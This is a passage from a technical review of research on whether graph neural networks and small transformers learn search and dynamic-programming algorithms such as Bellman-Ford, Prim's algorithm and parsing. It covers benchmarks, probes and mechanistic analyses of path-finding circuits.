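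If the four-round network uses the two-ended method, a researcher who knew only the textbook algorithm could easily miss that it searches. A probe for the forward costs would show them spreading from the start but never reaching a goal seven steps away. The network would still be searching, because it compares candidate routes at every node and again at the meeting point. Testing for the add-and-compare step itself would work better than testing for the order in which the textbook algorithm fills in its table.

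### One template for many algorithms

In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) complained that the general claim about dynamic programming rested on a single example, Bellman-Ford. They set out to describe exactly what dynamic programming algorithms share with graph neural networks.

Dynamic programming can be divided into three operations. Expanding lists the subproblems that a problem depends on, scoring works out what each subproblem's answer contributes, and recombining turns these scores into one answer. In Bellman-Ford, these operations are listing a node's neighbours, adding the edge weight to each neighbour's distance, and taking the minimum. A graph neural network similarly gathers the neighbours' numbers, computes messages from them, and combines the messages.

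Neural networks multiply and add, while Bellman-Ford adds and takes minima. Dudzik and Veličković handle this difference with semirings, which are sets of values with two operations, one of which distributes over the other as multiplication does over addition. Just as 2 × (3 + 4) equals 2 × 3 + 2 × 4, 2 + min(3, 4) equals min(2 + 3, 2 + 4), so addition can take the place of multiplication and the minimum can take the place of addition. A single diagram then describes both computations. Each copies inputs to wherever they are needed, combines them into messages with one operation, and combines the messages into outputs with the other.

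The diagram also helps show where a network and an algorithm don't match. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes by checking, for nodes u and w, whether a detour through a third node v is shorter. It has a result for each pair of nodes and a message for each triple, so a network that stores numbers only at single nodes fits it poorly. Dudzik and Veličković designed a version that sends messages for triples, and it did better on algorithms whose results are for edges.

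A template this broad covers much that isn't search. Xu and colleagues count the simulation of colliding objects as dynamic programming, because the program computes each new state of the system from the previous one. The simulation repeats this step, and it even takes a minimum to find which collision happens first. But the possible collisions aren't plans or actions under consideration, and the simulation has no goal that someone could change. So a researcher who found a repeated minimum inside a network would still have to find out what the numbers stood for.

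### Larger graphs and unfamiliar numbers

The 2019 theory deals with new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Bellman-Ford works on a graph of any size, so success on graphs much larger than those in training should be better evidence that a network has learned it. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies when networks can succeed outside the range of their training data.

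They began with perceptrons that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Outside the training range, such a perceptron's predictions soon follow a straight line in any direction away from zero. The researchers proved this for very wide two-layer perceptrons and observed it in many others. A perceptron trained to square small numbers will therefore be badly wrong about large ones. A perceptron trained on a linear function can continue it correctly if the training data cover enough directions.

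Each module's function only has to be easy to learn for the network to do well on familiar kinds of examples, but doing well beyond them requires a stricter alignment, in which the function is nearly linear. Adding a node's distance to an edge's length is linear, but taking a minimum is not. If the designer replaces the sum over neighbours with a minimum, the perceptron only has to learn the addition.

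If the network adds up its messages instead, the perceptrons have to compute the minimum themselves. They could approximate the smaller of a and b with the formula −log(e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ), which gives 5.993 for the two routes of 11 and 6. Perceptrons can learn the exponential and logarithm curves over the range of values they trained on, but outside that range the learned curves become straight lines and the approximation fails.

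The researchers hypothesized this about networks in general and proved it for one simple problem, finding the largest number of edges at any node of a graph. In their shortest-path experiments, networks with a built-in minimum performed well on unfamiliar graphs and edge weights, while networks that used sums did not. Errors were also larger when the training graphs had very few or very many edges, probably because the networks had learned a degenerate solution that happened to work on those graphs.

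Changing the inputs can have the same effect as changing the network. In another experiment, networks predicted how objects move under gravity, but did poorly with unfamiliar masses and distances. The researchers then supplied the gravitational pull between each pair of objects, calculated from the masses and positions already in the input. This added no information, but it left the networks with a linear function to learn, and their predictions improved.

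Success on larger graphs is therefore good evidence that a network has learned the addition in Bellman-Ford. It is much weaker evidence that training produced a search, because designers had built the comparison between candidates into the networks that succeeded.

### What a trained network has learned

Algorithmic alignment is a theory of what is easy to learn, so it can't show what a given trained network has learned. A network whose layout matches Bellman-Ford may have learned rules of thumb that work on its training graphs, and a badly matched network may have learned the algorithm from very many examples.

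Jegelka's survey includes a theorem about tasks where a graph neural network predicts a number for a graph. Suppose every larger graph contains some local pattern that never occurs in the training graphs. Then for any such task that a graph neural network can solve, there is another graph neural network, with at most three more layers, that is perfect on the training graphs and wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on the larger ones. A perfect training score therefore can't rule out the bad network, though the theorem doesn't imply that training will find it.

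Under strict conditions, though, a low training loss can show which algorithm a network has learned. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with a network that has only five adjustable numbers and takes a minimum over neighbours. It multiplies a neighbour's distance by one weight and the edge's length by another, and later multiplies the result by a third. The other two numbers are constants that it adds. The network performs a Bellman-Ford step if the multiplications cancel out and the constants do too, so weights of 2, 2 and ½ work as well as 1, 1 and 1. The researchers proved that a small enough error on eight suitable graphs, each with only one or two edges, guarantees that the network performs approximately this step on every graph.

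Larger networks have many more ways to fit a few examples, so Nerem and colleagues added a penalty for every non-zero weight. They calculated that a network with L layers, whose perceptrons each have m layers, needs mL + mK + K non-zero weights to run K passes of Bellman-Ford, or ten when L, m and K are all 2. They also designed training graphs that no network with fewer non-zero weights can fit accurately. Any network whose penalised loss is close enough to the minimum must then carry out K passes of Bellman-Ford on graphs of every size, with a proportionally small error.

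Gradient descent can't easily minimise a count of weights, so in their experiments the researchers penalised the weights' sizes instead. They trained a two-layer network with this penalty to perform two passes. Its error on the test graphs was 0.006, compared with 0.288 for a network trained without the penalty. They then ran each network three times in a row to get six passes. On random graphs with 1,000 nodes, the errors were 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

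Training taught both layers of the network the same step, but in different units. The layers had separate weights, so someone who looked for identical weights would have missed the repetition. The first layer multiplied both the node costs and the edge costs by some number a. The second layer divided the node costs by a before adding the next edge cost. If a were 2, the toll-road graph's cost of 4 at B would be 8 after the first layer. The second layer would halve it and add the toll of 2 to get 6.

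This result comes closer than the others to identifying the algorithm inside a trained network, but it depends on a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers built the minimum operation into the network, chose training graphs that would expose departures from Bellman-Ford, and knew which algorithm they were looking for. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will reach a low enough loss, as Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*.

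Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues avoid this problem by training only the step. Their perceptrons learn the instructions for a single node, written in binary, and never see a graph during training. The researchers then average the outputs of many such perceptrons, round the averages to zeros and ones, and use the result as the update in a graph neural network. The rounding removes small errors before they build up over the rounds. They prove that, with infinitely wide perceptrons and limits on memory and on the number of neighbours per node, this method can run Bellman-Ford and many other algorithms without any error, with high probability. The proof shows that learning a step can be enough to run a whole algorithm, but it leaves open whether a network trained only on final answers would find the step by itself.

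Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) give a broader guarantee in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*. It covers shortest paths, minimum spanning trees (sets of edges that connect all the nodes with the least total weight) and the knapsack problem (finding the most valuable set of items within a weight limit). Their method needs a finite training set such that every possible input, of any size, is close to some training example under a suitable measure of distance. It also penalises networks whose outputs can change too quickly as the input changes. The trained network is close to correct on the training examples. Neither its answer nor the correct answer changes much between a new input and the nearest training example, so the network must be close to correct on the new input too. They also prove that standard graph neural networks can't learn certain other tasks.

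This guarantee applies only to the network's outputs. A network could match Bellman-Ford's answers on every graph while using the two-ended method, so we couldn't infer its internal steps even from perfect answers.

Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, study how to recover an unknown step from a network that has already learned it. They consider algorithms in which every node in a graph stores one bit and repeatedly updates it by the same rule. Such an algorithm can find, for example, which nodes are reachable from a starting point. The rule is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next. Le and Weber assume that simple linear probes can read certain fragments of the algorithm from the large network's activations. Each fragment is the result of running the whole loop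 with one path through the tree as its rule. Under this assumption, their procedure can assemble the fragments into a small graph neural network that approximately reproduces the large one's answers.

The running time depends on 2ⁿˡʳ, where n is the number of nodes, l the number of rounds and r the depth of the tree. With ten nodes, three rounds and a depth of three, this is about 10²⁷. Le and Weber therefore present this as a theoretical result for graphs of a fixed size. The procedure must also be given the form of the loop and the number of rounds, so it could fill in a missing step but couldn't detect that a network was running a loop.

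## Networks trained to run greedy and dynamic-programming algorithms

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to carry out known algorithms, and can then compare each step a network takes with the correct one. Their training data often include labels for the intermediate steps. The theory of algorithmic alignment assumes these labels are available, but ordinary training lacks them.

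Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, used a design called encode-process-decode. At every step, an encoder turns the algorithm's current state, such as the cost stored at each node, into lists of numbers. A graph neural network called the processor then passes one round of messages between neighbouring nodes, and a decoder reads the next state from the result. This state goes back into the encoder, and the cycle repeats until another small network signals that the algorithm has finished. On the toll-road graph, the encoder would receive the costs 0, 1, 4 and ∞ after the first pass of Bellman-Ford. Training would push the decoder to output 0, 1, 4 and 6 and to name B as T's predecessor, the node before T on the best route to it.

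The designers built in the repetition by sharing the processor's weights across steps, and the labels specify what each step should produce, but the network still has to learn how to produce it. The best networks combined a node's messages by taking the maximum in each position, which can also find a minimum if the network flips the signs, so much of the comparison was built in too. After training on graphs of 20 nodes, these networks identified the correct predecessor for 89% of nodes in graphs of 100, compared with 44% for networks that averaged the messages and 37% for networks that summed them. Their accuracy fell to 68% on graphs of 1,500 nodes.

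### Prim's algorithm

Prim's algorithm is a greedy method for finding a minimum spanning tree. It starts at one node and repeatedly adds the lowest-weight edge that leads out of the tree. If the toll roads ran both ways, it would start at S, add A for 1, add B for 4 and then add T from B for 2. It never removes an edge, but unlike the greedy traveller, it always finds the best answer. Prim's algorithm has to compare all the edges leading out of the tree to add a single node, whereas Bellman-Ford compares the routes into each node separately. In the 2019 networks, the output stage makes Prim's comparison by scoring all the nodes outside the tree against each other.

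Veličković and colleagues also trained networks on the final answers alone. The table gives the share of final predecessors that each network got right.

| | Trained on every step | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford, 20 nodes | 97% | 96% |
| Bellman-Ford, 100 nodes | 89% | 79% |
| Prim, 20 nodes | 93% | 71% |
| Prim, 100 nodes | 90% | 24% |

Training on the intermediate steps mattered far more for Prim's algorithm, which may have more to do with the algorithm's length than with its being greedy. Prim's builds a tree of 100 nodes by adding 99 of them one at a time, while Bellman-Ford updates every node at once and often needs only a few passes. The network trained on every step of Bellman-Ford was also learning breadth-first search, which marks the nodes reachable from the start, moving one edge further out at each step. Without this second task, training on Bellman-Ford's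 steps gave 81% on 100 nodes, barely better than training on answers alone.

The networks' accuracy at individual steps gives a better idea of what they learned. On graphs of 20 nodes, the network trained only on Bellman-Ford's answers got 96% of the final predecessors right, but over the whole run its predecessors matched the algorithm's only 79% of the time. The network trained on every step matched them 97% of the time. With Prim's algorithm, even a network trained on every step didn't imitate the algorithm closely on large graphs. On 100 nodes, it chose the correct next node only 41% of the time, but 90% of its predecessors were right. The finished tree is the same whatever order its edges are added in, so the network could find most of it without following Prim's order.

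### The CLRS benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) applies the same approach to 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. Networks are trained on inputs with 16 nodes and tested on inputs with 64. The benchmark also records each algorithm's intermediate states, called hints.

The hints give the network much of each algorithm. The benchmark's designers tried to make every hint predictable from the previous one with a single round of messages. For example, textbook insertion sort moves an item left one place at a time until it fits, but the hints move it there in one step because a network can check every place at once. In the standard test, the program also runs the network for the correct number of steps.

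One of the dynamic-programming tasks is to find the order for multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest multiplications of single numbers. With matrices of sizes 10 × 30, 30 × 5 and 5 × 60, starting with the first two takes 4,500 multiplications, while starting with the last two takes 27,000. For longer chains, the algorithm finds the fewest multiplications needed for every stretch of the chain, using the results for shorter stretches to calculate those for longer ones.

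In 2022, the best designs averaged 82% on the benchmark's two greedy scheduling tasks and 71% on its three dynamic-programming tasks. Greedy algorithms were not consistently easier to learn, however, because scores on the graph algorithms, which the benchmark counts separately, varied widely within both types. The best scores for greedy graph algorithms were 91.5% for Dijkstra's and 69% for Prim's, and those for dynamic programs were 93% for Bellman-Ford and 29% for Floyd-Warshall.

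*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) has since raised the score over all 30 algorithms to 96.6%, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier design it lists. Its network scored 93% on the greedy tasks and 90% on the dynamic-programming ones. Like Floyd-Warshall, the network stores numbers for pairs of nodes and updates them using detours through other nodes. The designers therefore supplied the pattern of the step, but the network had to learn how to combine the two halves of a detour and how to weight each detour.

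Training a network to imitate an algorithm's steps more closely doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Most of FloydNet's results improved when Yu and colleagues trained it without hints. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) had found that hints didn't improve the final answers for most of the algorithms. On the task of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, FloydNet's layers held intermediate results similar to those of the textbook method. Yu and colleagues caution that this similarity alone doesn't show that the network follows the method.

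*Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) reports that discrete neural algorithmic reasoning solves several CLRS problems perfectly. This method separates numerical values from a small set of discrete states, and its operations closely mirror those of the algorithms. The paper also found that the method did not generalise well to problems where only approximate answers are practical.

### Networks that depart from the intended steps

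A network trained with labels for every step of an algorithm can still reach the answer another way. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort and applied its output decoder after each step instead of only at the end. By step 4, the decoder gave the correct order for half of 64 lists of 16 numbers, although insertion sort finished none of them before step 14. The network predicted the step labels, called hints, poorly throughout. Longer training might have improved these predictions, since the paper's loss curves cover 1,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 in the original benchmark.

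The network could use a shortcut, because every item can exchange messages with every other. Each item could count the items smaller than itself, which gives its final position directly. Mylonas and Spyropoulos don't establish that the network does this, because their early decoding shows when the answer becomes available but not how the network computes it.

They then designed a network that is much more likely to follow insertion sort. It links only neighbouring items, handles swaps separately from pointer movements, and forces each item back into one of a few discrete states after every step. Trained on lists of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test list of 64 and 128. When they removed the extra labels that tracked progress through the inner loop, it failed even on lists of 16. So they had to supply most of the algorithm for the network to run it faithfully.

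Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, found a failure that comparing the network with its training hints could not have revealed. They trained 23 copies of a network on breadth-first search, using the task from *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a benchmark with larger and sparser graphs. The copies differed only in random starting weights and the order of training examples. Six reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs, but on deep, dense graphs they began to mark nodes as reached too early. One copy was exact until step 16 and had marked the entire graph by step 17. In 99% of the training graphs, no node was more than five steps from the start, so training could rarely penalise this error.

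To find the cause, the researchers intervened on the trained networks. Besides the marks, each network carried a list of numbers from step to step, called its hidden state, and received the number of neighbours of every node as an input. Resetting the hidden state to zero every four steps, while keeping the marks, repaired five of the six networks. Setting the neighbour count to eight for every node repaired all six. Raising the count made the networks fail sooner. One failed after 48 steps when the input was set to about 13 neighbours per node, after 16 steps at about 15, and after two at 24.

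These experiments provide causal evidence about both the failure and the algorithm. The resets did not shorten the distance over which any of the networks searched correctly, so the networks could continue the search from the marks alone, as breadth-first search does. But the architecture and labels already supplied most of the step, since each network received its own marks back each time and could easily check whether any neighbour had one.

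### The parsing table

Studies of grammar usually give the network much less guidance. Researchers generate sentences from an artificial grammar and train an ordinary transformer to predict words, without showing it how the sentences were built. The transformer's layers don't share weights, so any step repeated across layers must be learned in training.

Parsing means working out how the words of a sentence group into phrases. Take "old men and women", which can mean that only the men are old or that everyone is. Suppose that "men" and "women" are phrases on their own and that the grammar has three rules for building larger units:

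- "old" followed by a phrase makes a phrase.
- "and" followed by a phrase makes a tail.
- A phrase followed by a tail makes a phrase.

A parsing algorithm fills in a table with an entry for each span, or run of neighbouring words. It starts with single words, then uses the entries it has stored to fill in those for longer spans.

| Span | Entry | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| old men | phrase | old + men |
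| men and | none | |
| and women | tail | and + women |
| old men and | none | |
| men and women | phrase | men + and women |
| old men and women | phrase | old + men and women, or old men + and women |

The repeated step joins two neighbouring spans if a rule allows it. This is dynamic programming with spans as the subproblems. The last row keeps both readings, and the algorithm would also need scores to choose between them.

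### What probes found in models of grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 12-layer transformers the size of GPT-2 small on much harder artificial grammars. The sentences were typically 200 to 350 symbols long, used only three symbols, and nested phrases up to seven levels deep. A reader can't tell from a few neighbouring symbols where a phrase ends, so parsing these sentences normally takes dynamic programming.

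Linear probes on the last layer could identify which phrase each symbol belonged to at each level. On the hardest grammar, their accuracy ranged from 86% to 100% depending on the level, compared with 45% to 71% for a transformer with random weights. The activations at the end of a phrase, or right next to it, were enough to identify the phrase. In the example, the entry for "old men" would be at "men" and the entry for "and women" at "women". To join the two, the model would have to copy information from "men" to "women". Allen-Zhu and Li found that attention favoured such links between the ends of adjacent phrases, even after they subtracted the effect of distance.

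This matches two parts of a dynamic program, its stored entries and the reads needed to combine them. However, the probes recovered only entries that belonged to the sentence's true structure. If the grammar had generated the sentence with only the men being old, the entry for "men and women" would be valid but unused. A search must also represent the candidates it rejects, and these experiments didn't test for those.

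The evidence from probes and attention is also correlational. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a transformer whose attention heads always average a fixed number of preceding symbols, whatever the sentence contains. Probes recovered phrases from this model at least as accurately as from the standard model, with 93% to 100% accuracy on the hardest grammar, so a model can encode phrases without attention that follows their boundaries. The standard model might still use such attention, but only an intervention on those attention links could show whether it does.

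Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, studied models that fill in a missing word using the words on both sides. They considered the inside-outside algorithm, which adds probabilities to the parsing table. The inside probability of a span is the chance that the grammar produces those words from a given kind of unit. For a unit of type A covering words i to j, it is

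α(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) × α(B, i, k) × α(C, k + 1, j),

where the sum runs over every split point k and every pair of units B and C. A second pass works out the outside probability, which covers the rest of the sentence. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the grammar generates the sentence with that unit in that place.

Suppose the grammar turns a phrase into "men" with probability 0.4, "women" with 0.3, "old" plus another phrase with 0.2, and a phrase plus a tail such as "and women" with 0.1. "Old men" then has an inside probability of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and an outside probability of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and their product is 0.0024. The whole sentence has a probability of 0.0048 because its two readings contribute 0.0024 each. Dividing 0.0024 by 0.0048 gives 0.5 for "old men", and the same calculation gives 0.5 for "men and women".

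Zhao and colleagues prove that this algorithm gives the best possible predictions of missing words when the text comes from such a grammar. They also design a transformer by hand that runs it. Each layer processes spans one word longer than the layer before, and later layers work back down to shorter spans. For a grammar of English and sentences of 25 words, the transformer would need about 50 layers with 1,600 attention heads each. An approximate version needs only 15 heads per layer, but still about 50 layers.

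They then trained ordinary models with up to 12 layers on text from the English grammar and probed them for the probability of each span. In the main 12-layer model, the predictions of a small neural-network probe correlated with the true values at 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. For linear probes, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.51. The neural-network probe's results are harder to interpret because, in a related test, it was also better at learning random labels.

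The results for shallower models cast doubt on whether the models fill in the table layer by layer. The hand-built transformer takes about ten layers to reach ten-word spans, yet the same kind of probe gave a correlation of 0.75 for these spans in a three-layer model and 0.68 in a one-layer model. Much of what the probes detect must come from a quicker approximation. The evidence is again correlational, and the probes recover only a single number per span, not the units or split points that produced it.

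Even a model that ran the inside-outside algorithm exactly would not be searching in the sense used here. The algorithm gives both readings of "old men and women" a probability, but it adds the probabilities and never chooses between the readings. Replacing the sum with a maximum would turn it into a search for the most likely reading, so a researcher who found the repeated step would have to check whether the network computes a sum or a maximum.

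### Test cases for a detector

Researchers could test methods for finding repeated steps on networks trained to run known algorithms. They could apply a method without giving it any information about the algorithm, then compare its findings with the algorithm's recorded steps. CLRS can generate as many examples as they need, and it includes four algorithms that sort the same lists by different steps. If four networks each learned the steps of a different one, a good method should distinguish the networks even though their outputs would be identical.

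The standard insertion-sort network shows that a network's training task does not reliably identify the algorithm it runs, so researchers would first have to confirm by intervention what each test network does. With Bellman-Ford on the toll-road graph, they could raise the stored cost of B from 4 to 12 after the first pass. A network that runs the algorithm should then give T a cost of 11 in the next pass, instead of 6, and switch T's predecessor from B to A. The discrete designs would be the easiest to check, because each item has only a few possible states after every step. A harder test would be to predict from the weights and activations of the breadth-first networks which copies will fail on deep graphs.

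A method that succeeded on these networks, which all have shared weights, might still miss a step that training had produced separately in several layers. The transformers trained on grammars are more realistic in this respect, but they have no exact answer key. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a program can fill in the same parsing table in exponentially many ways, by taking the entries in different orders and skipping different ones. They therefore looked for the parts that all the versions share, which are the entries on the true parse tree and the reads that combine them.

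## Small transformers trained to find paths

The clearest examples of a step repeated across layers with separate weights come from small transformers that learned to find paths. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a model with six layers and 1.2 million parameters on binary trees of 16 nodes. The prompt listed a tree's edges in random order, then named a goal, which was always a leaf, and the root. The model had to write out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

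Forks are the hard part. The model writes one node per forward pass and can't write out intermediate steps, so at each fork it has to determine in a single pass which child leads to the goal. Starting from the goal is easier because every node has only one parent, so there are no forks on the way up.

### Climbing one level per layer

Suppose the right path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 9, and the model is about to write the node after 1. The first layer only copies information. For each edge in the prompt, the layer's attention head copies the parent into the child's position, so the position of 9 also records that its parent is 2. The head also copies the goal, 9, into the last position, where the prediction will appear. Linear probes support this account. Their score for recovering both ends of an edge from the child's position rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it, on a scale from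 0 to 1.

In layer 2, the attention head at the last position finds the edge whose child is 9 and gets the parent, 2. The head in layer 3 does the same with 2 and gets 7. Layer 4 gets 4 and layer 5 gets 1. Since 1 is the current node, the next node on the path must be 4. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads and the whole procedure backward chaining. Layer 1 does the copying, so the other five layers can climb at most five edges in total.

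Training therefore produced the same step five times, even though the model had to learn it separately in each layer. The model may have learned the heads one at a time, since each additional head lets it handle paths one edge longer.

The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. The tester first states what an activation represents, then replaces it with the activation from a different input for which the statement predicts the same content. According to the backward-chaining account, the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal. Its output for the tree above should then be interchangeable with its output for any other tree in which that node is 7, even if the trees have nothing else in common. If the head also carried other information that the model needed, the swap would do damage. The score is

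(loss after the swap − loss of random guessing) / (loss of the intact model − loss of random guessing),

where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. If random guessing had a loss of 3, the intact model 0 and the scrubbed model 0.3, the score would be 0.9, meaning that the hypothesis preserved 90% of the model's performance.

For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 100%. On longer paths, the account still described the heads in the first four layers well, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Those two heads do something else when the goal is more than five edges away. So "deduction head" describes what a head does on some inputs, and a researcher who tested only long paths might have missed two of the five repetitions.

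### Paths of more than five edges

The model uses some tokens in the prompt as working memory. These register tokens are commas and other tokens that hold nothing useful, or whose contents the model has already copied elsewhere. The model copies other nodes of the tree into them, and the deduction heads climb from those nodes and from the goal at the same time. If the last position holds the path B → C → goal and a register holds A → E → B, the model can join the two at B and move up several levels at once.

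A probe recovered the expected partial paths from the registers with a score of 0.93. The researchers then replaced the registers' contents after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones.

The model also has a fallback heuristic. Its last two layers identify the current node's children and favour those that have children of their own, since a dead end can't lead to a distant goal. Every edge raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child, except that the attention heads ignore edges leaving the current node. Most nodes in the middle of the tree gain about as much as they lose, while leaves only lose. The current node's children don't lose anything, so those with children of their own score higher. The heuristic works well on long paths because a 16-node tree that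 contains a long path has few side branches.

The backward climb has the first two of the five marks of search because the model repeats the same function, and each use takes the previous result as input. It lacks the third because a node in a tree has only one parent, so there are never two candidates to compare. The fallback rule compares candidates, but only once and only by whether they are dead ends. The registers come closest to search because they hold several partial paths, and the model uses one that connects. The backward climb, the best-documented repeated step in an ordinary transformer, is therefore not a search by itself.

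Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary observations of other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

### Doubling the reach with every layer

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found a faster method in transformers trained on directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents as well as several children. Their six-layer models received a graph of up to 41 nodes, with a start node and a goal node, and had to output the next node on a path from start to goal.

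The method is called path merging. Each node's position holds a set of nodes downstream of that node. In every layer, the position copies the set held by some node at the far edge of its own set and merges the two sets. The method also works in the other direction, with sets of upstream nodes.

For example, on a railway line with stations numbered from 0 to 32, the first layer reads the edges, so each station's set reaches the next station. The second layer copies station 1's set into station 0's, which then reaches station 2. By then, station 2's set reaches station 4, so the third layer copies it into station 0's set, which then reaches station 4. The fourth layer extends station 0's set to station 8. The table compares this ideal case with backward chaining.

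| After layer | Edges covered by climbing | Edges covered by path merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 |

Path merging needs fewer layers but more computation in each, because every station builds its own set, including those that turn out not to matter. Station 0 can jump from 4 to 8 only because station 4 has been building its set all along.

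This is closer to search than climbing a tree is. The start node may have several children, and each child gets a yes-or-no score for whether its set contains the goal. But a probe for the textbook order of steps could miss this method, as it could miss the two-ended version of Bellman-Ford.

### Reconstructing a computation from scratch

Saparov and colleagues wanted a method of analysis that didn't require knowing the algorithm beforehand. They reconstruct a computation graph, which is a diagram of the useful transfers of information inside the model, separately for each input:

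1. Run the model on the input and record its activations and attention weights.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight that feeds the answer to zero, and separately to a large value. If either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than a threshold, mark that weight as important.
3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and also mark weights that affect the important weights in the last layer.
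4. Find out why each important transfer happens. Replace one node's name in the prompt with an unused name, or erase one position's label, and check whether the two tokens involved still match. This shows what information each token must hold for the transfer to take place.
5. Work forward from the first layer and keep only the transfers whose required information earlier transfers could have delivered. Then discard any that don't lead to the answer.

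The researchers bring in path merging only after these steps, when they interpret the result. They label each transfer as a merge or as a copy from a node downstream of the start or goal, and set aside those that are neither. They count an input as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carries every node on the correct path to the final answer. They examined 2,000 inputs, 100 for each level of difficulty, and path merging explained almost all of them in the trained models. The method does not find the algorithm in every model, since it did not find it in an untrained one.

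Because the researchers excluded other kinds of transfer, the test shows that the models merge paths but not that this is all they do. The researchers acknowledge that the models may run other algorithms or heuristics at the same time on some inputs. Many merges also failed to combine the largest sets available. The models had more layers than their graphs required, so training did not require them to double their reach with every merge.

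The method takes a lot of computation. A six-layer model with one attention head per layer and 128 tokens of input has 6 × 128² = 98,304 attention weights, and the number of runs grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of changes to the input. A model with 100 layers and 1,000 tokens of input would have 100 million attention weights even with one head per layer. Someone also has to recognise the algorithm in the finished diagrams, which was easier here because the researchers already had path merging in mind.

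### The influence of the training graphs

Whether a model learned path merging depended on the graphs it was trained on. Saparov and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps of search needed from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Graphs with randomly placed edges usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly on larger lookaheads. The researchers therefore designed a balanced training set in which every lookahead was equally common and extra nodes and edges made simple shortcuts useless. A model trained on this set was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but not more.

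With the model's size fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded shrank towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger models didn't need noticeably less training to learn graphs of 31 nodes, and letting models write out a search step by step didn't remove the difficulty with larger graphs. The researchers concluded in 2024 that future transformers would not solve the search task with standard training, though they allowed that much larger models might succeed and that other training methods or designs might help.

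This has held up poorly as a forecast of what language models would be able to do. The Graphwalks benchmark gives a model a long list of edges and asks which nodes a breadth-first search reaches at a given depth. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* lists GPT-5.2 at 94% on prompts of under 128,000 tokens. On longer prompts, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 80% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5%. These graphs are far larger than any in the 2024 experiments. But these models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their training involves much more than predicting the next node. The scores therefore don't measure how far the models can search in one forward pass, which was the main subject of the experiments.

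*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation of why small transformers fail to learn such algorithms. The models had to predict which pairs of nodes in a graph were connected. A two-layer model was almost perfect on random graphs of 20 nodes, but almost always failed on a graph made of two separate chains of ten. It had learned to treat two nodes as connected if both had many neighbours, which is usually right in random graphs.

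The researchers prove that a simplified transformer with L layers and no negative weights can solve this task for distances of up to 3ᴸ edges and no further. The reach triples with each layer because an attention layer multiplies its input by itself to decide where to attend, then multiplies the result by the input again. If the input is a table A of which nodes are neighbours, the output contains A³, whose entries give the number of three-step walks between each pair of nodes. Two layers reach nine edges, the length of a ten-node chain, so the two-layer model had enough layers for the chains and failed because of its training data.

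The algorithm can't connect nodes more than 3ᴸ edges apart, but the shortcut often can, so training on graphs with such connected pairs favours the shortcut. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs from the training data, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned a method that worked on the chains. Removing too many graphs was also harmful. One-layer models can reach three edges, but those trained only on distances of up to two did not generalise to three.

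This result is useful for detecting search because it predicts when training will favour a repeated step over a shortcut. However, the step is a multiplication that adds up walks, and the model never has to choose between them. This computation has the first two marks of search but not the fourth.

### Proofs that training finds the step

Some of the strongest results about learning concern models that write out their steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can train a transformer with only one layer to do the tree task from Brinkmann and colleagues by writing the path from the goal up to the root, one node at a time. At each step, the attention head finds the edge in which the current node is the child and outputs the parent. A deduction head does the same thing, but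 its result goes to the next layer instead of into the text.

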